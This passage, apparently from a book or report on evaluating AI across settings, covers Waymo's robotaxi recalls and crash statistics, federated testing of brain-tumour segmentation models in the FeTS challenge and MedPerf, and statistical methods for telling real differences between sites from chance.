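A company can also expand its operating domain without entering a new city. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (The Next Web, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*) and eventually allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Even in a familiar city, freeways are a new setting, with higher speeds and different kinds of road closure.

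Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June and amended on 2 July, lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it detects and responds to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

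Waymo gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the zone. Neither cause is specific to one city. However, the triggers were ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area, and this difference may be why the measures taken after Phoenix did not prevent the events in California a month later.

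The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions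 and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and on 19 November filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without mileage figures it is unclear whether the June update reduced the rate. The rate could have fallen if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn. California's decision doesn't depend on whether it did. A car that drives at speed into a lane where people are working could kill several of them, so even a reduced rate may be too high.

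### Officers who direct traffic by hand

The second recall of 19 November concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

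A truck can pass in front of an officer in any city, so this looks like another general fault. The meaning of an officer's signals depends more on the place. California's order cited a car that tried to pass a "traffic break", in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway. A company could teach its software about traffic breaks before opening in California, but it can't prepare a separate rule for every instruction an officer might improvise. When an instruction is improvised, the car needs something like Hogan's caution.

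### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles.

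The release went to the whole fleet, so the problem was not specific to Austin, and other records support this. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of a single car passing a stopped bus, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) lists six violations in Atlanta as well as 19 in Austin. Austin may stand out partly because its school district counted the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites the district's 19 incidents and the district's request that the cars stay off the road while children travel to and from school.

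The stated cause doesn't explain why the violations continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but by mid-January the district had recorded 24 violations, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after it (Reuters' account, in Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Later changes may have solved the problem, but a citation requires someone to see and report the car, so having no citations is weaker evidence than a planned test with buses in several cities.

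The fault also appeared in a city where Waymo was already operating. As with tuberculosis software, a new version can fail where an earlier one succeeded, so passing a city's tests once is not enough.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

None of this means that the cars crash more than people do, and the available figures point strongly the other way. Waymo has published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It gives the percentage reduction compared with human drivers over the same distance and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts can be estimated:

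| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. The last figure is based on only about three serious crashes, so chance alone could have changed it. The usual 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

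Waymo produced these figures, although Quartz reports that the research behind an earlier edition was peer-reviewed and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own result, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds.

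The results by city are less uniform. The last column below comes from an earlier edition of Waymo's figures.

| City | Driverless miles through June 2026 | All crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo, earlier edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 35% lower | 89% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 71% lower | 62% lower |
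| Austin | 21.1 million | 4% higher | 81% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | – | – |

The two percentage columns can differ because they cover different crashes. San Francisco's traffic may produce many minor collisions that a robotaxi can't avoid, such as when another car rolls into it at a light. Austin's 4% increase rests on a small sample, and Waymo cautioned in the earlier edition that it had not driven enough in Austin or Los Angeles for statistically significant results. The table is not strong enough evidence to rank the four cities by safety.

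### Comparing drivers on the same streets

A fair comparison has to allow for where the cars drive. EVwire describes Waymo's human benchmark as the crash rate of people on the same surface streets in the cities it serves. An evaluator can calculate such a benchmark by dividing a city into areas, finding the human crash rate in each, and weighting each rate by the share of robotaxi miles driven there:

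adjusted benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here h is the human crash rate in an area and w is the area's share of robotaxi miles.

Take an invented city in which robotaxis work mostly in the crowded centre, while people do most of their driving in the suburbs:

| | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
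| Centre | 6.0 | 4.5 | 20% | 80% |
| Suburbs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 80% | 20% |

The city-wide averages are

people: 0.2 × 6.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.8

robotaxis: 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.9

so the robotaxis appear to crash 39% more often than people. The adjusted benchmark is

0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 5.2

and the robotaxis' rate of 3.9 is 25% below it, which matches the 25% reduction in each area. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult adjusted for clinic for the same reason. Without such an adjustment, a company could also make its cars look safer than they are by keeping them on quiet streets.

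Adjusting the benchmark for location doesn't adjust it for weather. When Waymo parks its cars during a storm, people keep driving, and their crashes may still count in the benchmark. The effect is probably small. If people drove 5% of their miles in heavy rain and crashed twice as often per mile in those conditions, including those miles would raise the benchmark by about 5%, far too little to explain an 82% reduction.

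A bigger limitation is that the benchmark is drawn from surface streets, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened.

### What the crash rates can't yet measure

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the distance that Waymo's analysis covers, so one fatal crash more or less would change the result a lot. The death rate on the streets Waymo uses may also differ from the national average.

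The problem is worse for a single new city. If Atlanta's human crash rates match the average for the five cities, human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there, but only about two serious ones. The record in Atlanta could soon show whether the cars cause fewer injuries than people do. Even a record with no serious crashes would be weak evidence that the cars cause fewer of them, because human drivers would also have none over that distance about one time in six.

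Crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour behind the recalls. If a car passes a school bus or drives between workers in a construction zone without hitting anyone, those miles still count as crash-free. When a crash does occur, the rate doesn't show whether a careful driver would have avoided it. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation and, according to The Next Web, is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street with a crossing guard and children nearby.

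Some failures affect many cars at once, because every car in a fleet may run the same software, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes independently. In April 2026, a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stuck in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web. An average over past miles is little help in predicting how often such failures will happen or how much harm they could do, for example by blocking ambulances.

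### London, Tokyo and denser traffic

Waymo's expansion plans for 2026 included London and Tokyo. Its US record is good evidence that its cars can avoid collisions in five metropolitan areas with different street layouts. Much of that ability should carry over, since a pedestrian stepping off a kerb looks much the same anywhere. But traffic in both new cities keeps to the left, and each city has its own road signs, construction barriers and police signals. In the recorded-data experiments, a planner trained in Boston did far worse in Singapore, but it had no chance to train on local streets, as Waymo can before it opens in a new city.

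Some faults found in American cities may not matter abroad. Britain has no general rule that traffic must stop for a school bus, so the error of not stopping for one could hardly occur in London. But the underlying weakness, that a rule against obstructing others overrode a rule about waiting, could show up in another situation, perhaps at a pedestrian crossing.

The percentages won't carry over directly either, because they depend on how well local people drive. Waymo's cars had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for the human benchmark, which gives the 82% reduction. If the human rate in another city were only 1.9, cars that performed exactly as they do in the US would show a 63% reduction. Evaluators there need a local benchmark that counts injuries in the same way.

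US results are least useful for predicting how robotaxis will perform in cities where motorcycles, handcarts and pedestrians share the road and drivers pay little attention to lanes. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain might have very few crashes there but make little progress, like the rule-based planner in the simulated German streets. The car on Oak Street blocked a lane one morning, but this could happen all day in a city where the traffic is always unusual for the software. A test there should therefore count blocked roads, unfinished trips and calls for remote help as well as crashes.

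## Testing a model inside hospitals that cannot share their data

Waymo can compare its record in different cities because it owns the cars and the data they collect. A company that makes software for reading brain scans needs scans that belong to hospitals, which often don't share them because of privacy law, ownership disputes or fear of losing patients' trust. With federated evaluation, the company instead sends its software to the hospitals, which run it on their own scans and return only the scores.

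The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge was the first competition to test models this way. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 results for 41 models and 2,625 patients from 32 institutions on six continents. The models outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Doctors use such outlines to plan surgery and radiotherapy and to judge whether treatment is working.

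### From an agreed task to a set of scores

The organisers first had to make sure that every hospital measured the same thing, so they defined three tumour regions, each inside the next. The enhancing tumour lights up after an injection of contrast dye, the tumour core adds dead tissue, and the whole tumour adds the swollen tissue around it. Each patient needed the same four kinds of MRI scan, taken before surgery, so the test can't show how well the models work when one of the four is missing.

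Experts at the hospitals then marked the regions on their own patients' scans. The organisers asked them to start from outlines that existing models had drawn and to correct the mistakes. This saves time but could favour models similar to those that drew the outlines, because an expert who is unsure about an edge may leave it where the model put it.

Each team packed its model into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run so that it works the same way on different computers. The organisers tried the containers on a few training images before sending them out. Every hospital used the same scoring code, which prevents the kind of mismatch that gave three government institutes different mathematics scores for one model.

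Hospital staff installed the testing software and checked it with a reference model, first on practice cases and then on local scans. They then ran the competing models. Running all 41 models on 100 patients' scans took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model per patient. Setting up the system at all the hospitals took several weeks because the organisers had to solve technical problems remotely, mostly using log files, emails and video calls.

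The images stayed at the hospitals, and the organisers received scores for each patient. They ranked the models within each hospital and then averaged those ranks across hospitals.

### The Dice score

The main measure, the Dice score, compares the region a model marks with the region an expert marks:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (model's volume + expert's volume).

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Suppose the expert marks 100 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. The model marks 80, and 72 of them are also in the expert's region. Then

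Dice = 2 × 72 / (80 + 100) = 0.80.

The overlap measure used for traffic detectors would give the same two regions a score of 72 / 108, or 0.67, so scores from the two fields aren't comparable.

A high Dice score can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a patient has a main tumour of 950 voxels and a separate spot of 50. A model that outlines the main tumour perfectly but misses the spot scores 2 × 950 / (950 + 1,000), or about 0.97, even though the spot matters for planning radiotherapy. The challenge therefore also measured the distance between the model's outline and the reference outline, ignoring the most distant 5% of points, which would usually reveal a missed spot of this size.

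### Good typical results and some bad failures

When two experts outline the same tumour, their Dice score averages about 0.83. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most hospitals, so it handled typical patients well, even though 24 of the 32 institutions had supplied no training images. These scores don't show that the model outlines tumours better than an expert, because many of the experts' outlines began as software output.

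The median also hides the worst cases. Average scores were lower at several hospitals, including those numbered 10, 11, 16 and 30 in the paper, mostly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Zenk's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data*, reports that the models lacked robustness in the worst cases at 13 of the 32 institutions. The top-ranked model failed on some patients even at hospitals that had supplied training images of other patients.

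The best models scored about the same at any one hospital, and scores differed much more between hospitals than between those models. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore gain less from picking the overall winner than from checking how well any of them works on its own patients.

The competition revealed little about how to build a model that works more reliably across hospitals. Of the 41 models, 36 came from an earlier competition, BraTS 2021, whose organizers had not told teams which hospital each training image came from. These older models took the first six places. Only one of the five new entries used a method aimed at differences between hospitals.

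### Looking for the causes without the images

The organisers could inspect failures only on scans they held centrally. Among those with bad scores, they found several recurring mistakes. Models marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour, missed small enhancing spots away from the main tumour, and sometimes marked dead tissue almost at random. These mistakes explain bad scores for individual patients, but not why some hospitals did worse than others. Zenk and colleagues say they would have needed more information about each case to explain those differences, and hospitals often withhold it for privacy reasons.

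Some of the experts' outlines were also wrong. After the competition, 16 institutions shared outlines for 1,201 patients. One organiser reviewed them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines, careless drawing and duplicate scans. In 43 cases, the expert had marked blood as enhancing tumour, probably because both look bright on the scan taken after the dye is given. If the outlines that were not shared had the same error rate, those for roughly 150 more patients contained major errors that no organiser could check.

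Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training images contain some of the same errors. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour is scored as correct wherever the local expert makes the same mistake.

Hospitals could find many of these errors themselves by comparing their outlines with those of a strong model. When the organisers did this, the fifth of patients with the lowest Dice scores accounted for 54.4% of the major errors, or about 68 errors among 240 patients (28%), compared with 57 among the other 961 (6%). But if staff recheck only the patients on whom the model and the expert disagree, they will correct errors that lower the model's score and leave those that raise it, so they should also recheck a random sample of the rest.

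Another remedy is to have one group of experts mark the scans from every hospital. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, reports that the organisers of a follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, were considering this because experts' experience varied between hospitals. The central experts would work remotely, but hospitals would have to let outsiders view the images.

### Averaging over patients or over hospitals

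Once the scores are in, the choice of average can decide which model wins. Suppose two models get these Dice scores at three hospitals:

| | Patients | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hospital B | 80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Hospital C | 20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Average over patients | | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Average over hospitals | | 0.77 | 0.83 |

For Model 1, the average over patients is

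(400 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60) / 500 ≈ 0.87

and the average over hospitals is

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

The average over patients is the expected score for a patient picked at random from all 500. It suits a health service that will use the model at these three hospitals and wants the best result for its patients as a whole. The average over hospitals is the expected score at a hospital picked at random from the three, so it is more useful for judging how well the model works in different settings. Staff at hospital C should use their own hospital's row instead of either average, and choose Model 2 if 20 patients are enough to trust the difference.

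FeTS gave every hospital equal weight so that a few large ones would not decide the ranking, but this makes chance results at small hospitals count for more. In the example, a patient at hospital C has 20 times as much influence on the hospital average as a patient at hospital A. If a model's score for one patient at C fell from 0.80 to 0, the hospital average would drop by 0.013 and the patient average by only 0.0016. Small sites are common in this field. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), the plan for the 2027 edition, describes 26 institutions with between 4 and 542 training cases each. Nineteen have fewer than 50.

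Another drawback of averaging ranks, as FeTS did, is that a rank doesn't show how large a difference was. If Model 1 had scored 0.85 at hospital B, it would have narrowly beaten Model 2 at two of the three hospitals and had the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67, despite scoring 0.60 at hospital C. Publishing each model's score at its worst hospital alongside the ranking would make such a failure visible.

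### MedPerf

FeTS used MedPerf, an open-source platform for running this kind of test on any medical model. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A committee defines the clinical task and supplies three software containers: one prepares each hospital's data, one holds a reference model, and one calculates the scores. Developers then submit their own models. Hospital staff review each model before running it, and nothing goes to the central server until they have approved the results.

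Hospitals often need several months to negotiate an agreement to share data. MedPerf's developers hope to shorten the negotiations with standard terms that, for example, forbid a hospital from reverse-engineering a model. But according to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), the platform has no complete system for translating between hospitals' data formats, so the creators of each benchmark have to supply their own program for preparing the data. MLCommons calls data preparation a major bottleneck.

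FeTS 2.0 uses MedPerf for a harder task, outlining what remains of a glioblastoma after treatment. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined. They first trained a model by federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends back the changes to the model. The training covered 10,208 scans at 53 sites. Seven sites then tested the finished model on 1,568 scans, using a new browser-based version of MedPerf, according to MLCommons. The study's lead investigator said the sites could work in their own time without much technical support, and that such support had been a large part of the effort in 2022.

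*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions a model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. Mitchell does not name the model or say how accuracy was measured, so the gap could come from different patients, different labels or a real failure to transfer.

### What a score can reveal about a patient

Scores contain far less information than images or the model updates that hospitals send back in federated learning. MedPerf can run a test without a network connection, which makes it easier to check what leaves the hospital. But scores from small groups can reveal something about one person.

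Suppose a hospital reports an average Dice score of 0.85 for 20 patients and, a week later, 0.82 for the same 20 plus one more. The scores add up to 17.00 and then 17.22, so the new patient scored 0.22. Anyone who knows who joined the group can tell that the model did badly on that person's scan, perhaps because the tumour is unusual. A hospital can reduce this risk by refusing to report on very small groups and by not publishing a new average after each patient.

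FeTS collected scores for individual patients, so nobody would have needed to do the subtraction. These scores are hard to link to a person if they come with no other details. Adding age, sex or scanner type would help organisers understand why a model fails, but it would also make patients easier to identify.

Developers take a risk too, because a hospital that receives a model could copy it or try to reconstruct the images it was trained on. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that keeps the model and the patient data encrypted in the computer's memory during the test. Mitchell reports that neither the participants nor Google can see them. This version runs on Google's computers, so the test no longer takes place entirely inside the hospital.

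### Hospitals with fewer resources

The 2022 competition included sites in Africa and South America, and staff of hospitals in Ibadan and Kano in Nigeria co-wrote its results paper. But the paper identifies hospitals only by number, so readers can't tell whether the models did worse in Nigeria than in Germany. Zenk and colleagues call for more cases from under-represented regions.

The more recent MedPerf test covered a narrower geographic range, with all seven of its sites in North America and Europe, and none of the 53 training sites was in Africa. The 2027 competition will include scans from sub-Saharan Africa, with tumour outlines corrected by local radiologists, but the organisers will score the entries in a simulator that treats each institution's data as a separate site. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) reports that the 2024 edition also kept all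 its sites on one machine. A simulation can show how well a method works on African patients' scans, but not whether an African hospital could run the test.

Testing a model inside a hospital takes a suitable graphics processor, someone to install the software and an expert to mark the scans. In 2022, technical problems kept five of the 32 institutions from running all the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. Many results were missing because the graphics hardware couldn't run the older models. A hospital with unusual or outdated equipment can therefore drop out of the results, even though its scans may be the ones a model most needs to be tested on.

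With cloud computing, such a hospital would not have to buy a graphics processor. But the hospital would still have to upload large MRI files, perhaps over a connection as slow as those in the Thai eye clinics, and get permission to send patients' scans elsewhere. It might be simpler to lend the hospital a computer and pay a local radiologist to mark the scans, which the hospital could then also use to test the next version of the model.

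## Separating real differences between places from chance

Scores in the FeTS challenge differed more between hospitals than between the leading models, but at the smaller hospitals some of the difference could be due to chance. Before looking for the cause of a gap between two places, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### How many cases each site needs

Suppose a system is right in 85 of 100 cases at a new clinic. With the usual 95% confidence, the margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is

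1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.07,

so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 78% to 92%. If it scored 90% at its home hospital, these 100 cases can't show whether it does worse at the clinic.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 85%, in a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an evaluator needs this many cases at each site:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

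The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, or power. With 100 cases per site, the power is only about 19%, so about four out of five such tests would miss the fall. A small test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that performance carried over. Smaller falls take far more data to detect, about 2,500 cases per site for a fall from 90% to 87.5%.

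For sensitivity, where only people with the disease count, each site would have to screen about 13,600 people if 5% of them have it.

Two models tested on the same scans are easier to compare, because a difficult scan tends to be difficult for both. Comparisons between groups of patients lack this advantage, as Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical imaging models on subgroups. Each site has its own patients, so chance variation in which patients are sampled affects each site's results separately.

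Systems that predict a patient's risk also need to be checked for calibration, meaning that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, assuming that its predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed risk still ranged from 0 to about 30%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without. Riley and colleagues accept this as a starting point but recommend calculating the sample size needed for each model and setting.

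### Comparing many sites at once

Twenty sites make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If a system works equally well at all of them, testing every pair at the 5% level will still flag about 9 or 10 pairs as different. Comparing only the best and worst sites is also misleading. If true accuracy is 90% everywhere and each site tests 100 cases, the best and worst sites will typically score about 11 points apart.

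Corrections for multiple comparisons set a stricter limit on each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the sites were the same. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 190 tests a pair counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. Holm's method uses the same limit for the smallest p-value, then 0.05/189 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its limit. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

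The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, which suits a first search for sites to examine more closely.

In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to the 36 pairs formed by nine language models, using their published scores on the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. These gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and by a rough calculation each would have been significant if tested alone. A ranking of sites with a few hundred cases each would have much wider margins of error.

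Stricter tests require more data. To detect a difference between 90% at one of the 20 sites and 85% at another at the Bonferroni limit, an evaluator would need about 1,750 cases per site instead of 680. Sutariya and Petersen suggest comparing each group with everyone outside it, which takes only 20 tests here. About 790 cases per site would then be enough to detect one site at 85% when the rest are at 90%. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the correction then doesn't count the comparisons the evaluator has already made by eye.

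### Pooling sites while letting each differ

A correction makes it harder to flag a site wrongly, but it doesn't give a better estimate of how well the system works there. A hierarchical model can, because it estimates all the sites together. It assumes that each site has its own true performance and that these values vary around an overall average. It then moves each site's result towards that average:

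estimate = w × site's own result + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true performance between sites, and SE is the standard error, a measure of the chance variation in one site's result. Suppose the overall average is 90%, τ is 3 points and two clinics both score 80%:

| Cases at the clinic | SE | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.22 | 87.8% |
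| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.85 | 81.5% |

The model treats most of the small clinic's shortfall as bad luck and most of the large clinic's as real. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending language-model tests early, combines nine comparisons with a similar model, which moves the noisiest results furthest towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version for accuracy scores that helps when some tasks have only a few questions.

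The small clinic may really be at 80%, perhaps because its X-ray machine is old, and an estimate of 87.8% would then be falsely reassuring. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the raw result alongside the pooled one. They can also add the machine's age to the model, so that the clinic's estimate moves towards the average for clinics with old machines.

### How much sites truly differ

Heterogeneity is variation between sites in true performance or effect, beyond what chance would produce. The τ in the hierarchical model measures it. A confidence interval for the average can be narrow even when sites differ a lot, so it is not a measure of heterogeneity.

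Many papers report I² instead, the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) explains why I² can't show how far apart the sites are. If τ is 1 point and each site's standard error is 0.2 points, I² is 96%. If both are 5 points, I² is only 50%, although the sites differ five times as much.

For someone deciding whether to use a system at a new site, the most useful figure is the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true result at another site of the same kind. The usual formula is

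average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is now the standard error of the average and t depends on the number of sites (about 2.14 for 16). *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies it to the accuracy of medical prediction models, but it works for treatment effects too.

The Kenyan trial of AI advice provides an example. Across its 16 clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated a pooled odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.12, and a τ of 0.22 on the log-odds scale. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend converting such a figure into a multiplier, here e^0.22, or about 1.25. About two thirds of clinics should then have a true odds ratio within a factor of 1.25 of the average. The range for 95% of clinics is

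0.76 × e^(±1.96 × 0.22) ≈ 0.49 to 1.17.

This treats the average of 0.76 as exact. Its own interval implies a standard error of about 0.21 on the log scale, and including it gives

0.76 × e^(±2.14 × √(0.22² + 0.21²)) ≈ 0.4 to 1.5.

At another clinic like these, AI advice could plausibly cut the odds of treatment failure by more than half or raise them by nearly half. This range is approximate because the trial used a Bayesian model.

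Even this range assumes that τ is 0.22, and the trial's interval for τ runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At 0.01, the true odds ratio would be almost the same in every clinic. At 0.67, the spread between clinics alone would give a range of odds ratios from 0.20 to 2.8. Agweyu and colleagues describe the heterogeneity as low, which fits the central estimate, but 196 treatment failures are too few to rule out a large spread. Nearly all the clinics' estimates favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the trial's model had pulled each one towards the pooled estimate.

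With few sites, the prediction interval is unreliable. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested the published methods in simulations with 3 to 100 studies. A 95% interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects but some cover far fewer, and readers can't tell which kind they have. Chatfield and colleagues therefore advise also reporting the uncertainty in τ.

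### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers with data from several sites can estimate how well their system will work at a new one. They train it on all the sites but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until each site has been left out once. They then train the final system on all the data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends this over setting aside one region for testing, because it uses the data more efficiently and shows how much performance varies between sites.

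In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts how well patients recover from bleeding around the brain, using data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies. The AUC averaged 0.74 but ranged across the studies from 0.52, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84. A team with data from only one of these studies could have concluded that the model was useless or excellent, depending on the study. Chance is unlikely to explain the lowest score, which came from a study of 327 patients and had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.59, far below the average.

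Other models perform nearly as well at new sites. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026) tested a model on 1,782 patients from four hospitals in the Bangladeshi capital. Its AUC was 0.769 on the patients used to build it and 0.753 when each hospital in turn was left out of training and used for testing. All four hospitals are in one city, so the result can't show how the model would perform in a rural clinic. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of heart-disease models, likewise warns that testing can't show how a model would perform in types of care or populations missing from the data.

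The data left out of training has to match what will be new when the system is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If recordings from the same person appear in both training and testing, the score can't show how well the system works on new people, even if the developers repeat the test many times. Likewise, to claim that a system works in new hospitals, developers have to leave whole hospitals out of training. Data from the test site must also stay out of every other step that learns from data, including choosing inputs and pretraining. The driving planners would fail this requirement if they were pretrained on pictures of the test city, as they may have been.

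### More sites or more cases

Baygin and colleagues also warn that leaving out one site at a time gives very uncertain results when there are few sites. Testing more patients at the same sites does little to help, as the variance of the average shows. With k sites and n cases at each, it is

τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k × n).

More cases per site shrink only the second term. The table assumes an average accuracy of 90% and a τ of 5 points:

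| Sites | Cases per site | Total cases | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | ±5.1 points |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±2.6 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

Ten times as many cases at the same four sites hardly changes the margin, while spreading the original 2,000 over 20 sites halves it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents, with tasks in place of sites. In its example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of the 400 runs. Treating the runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, because the test covered only 20 tasks.

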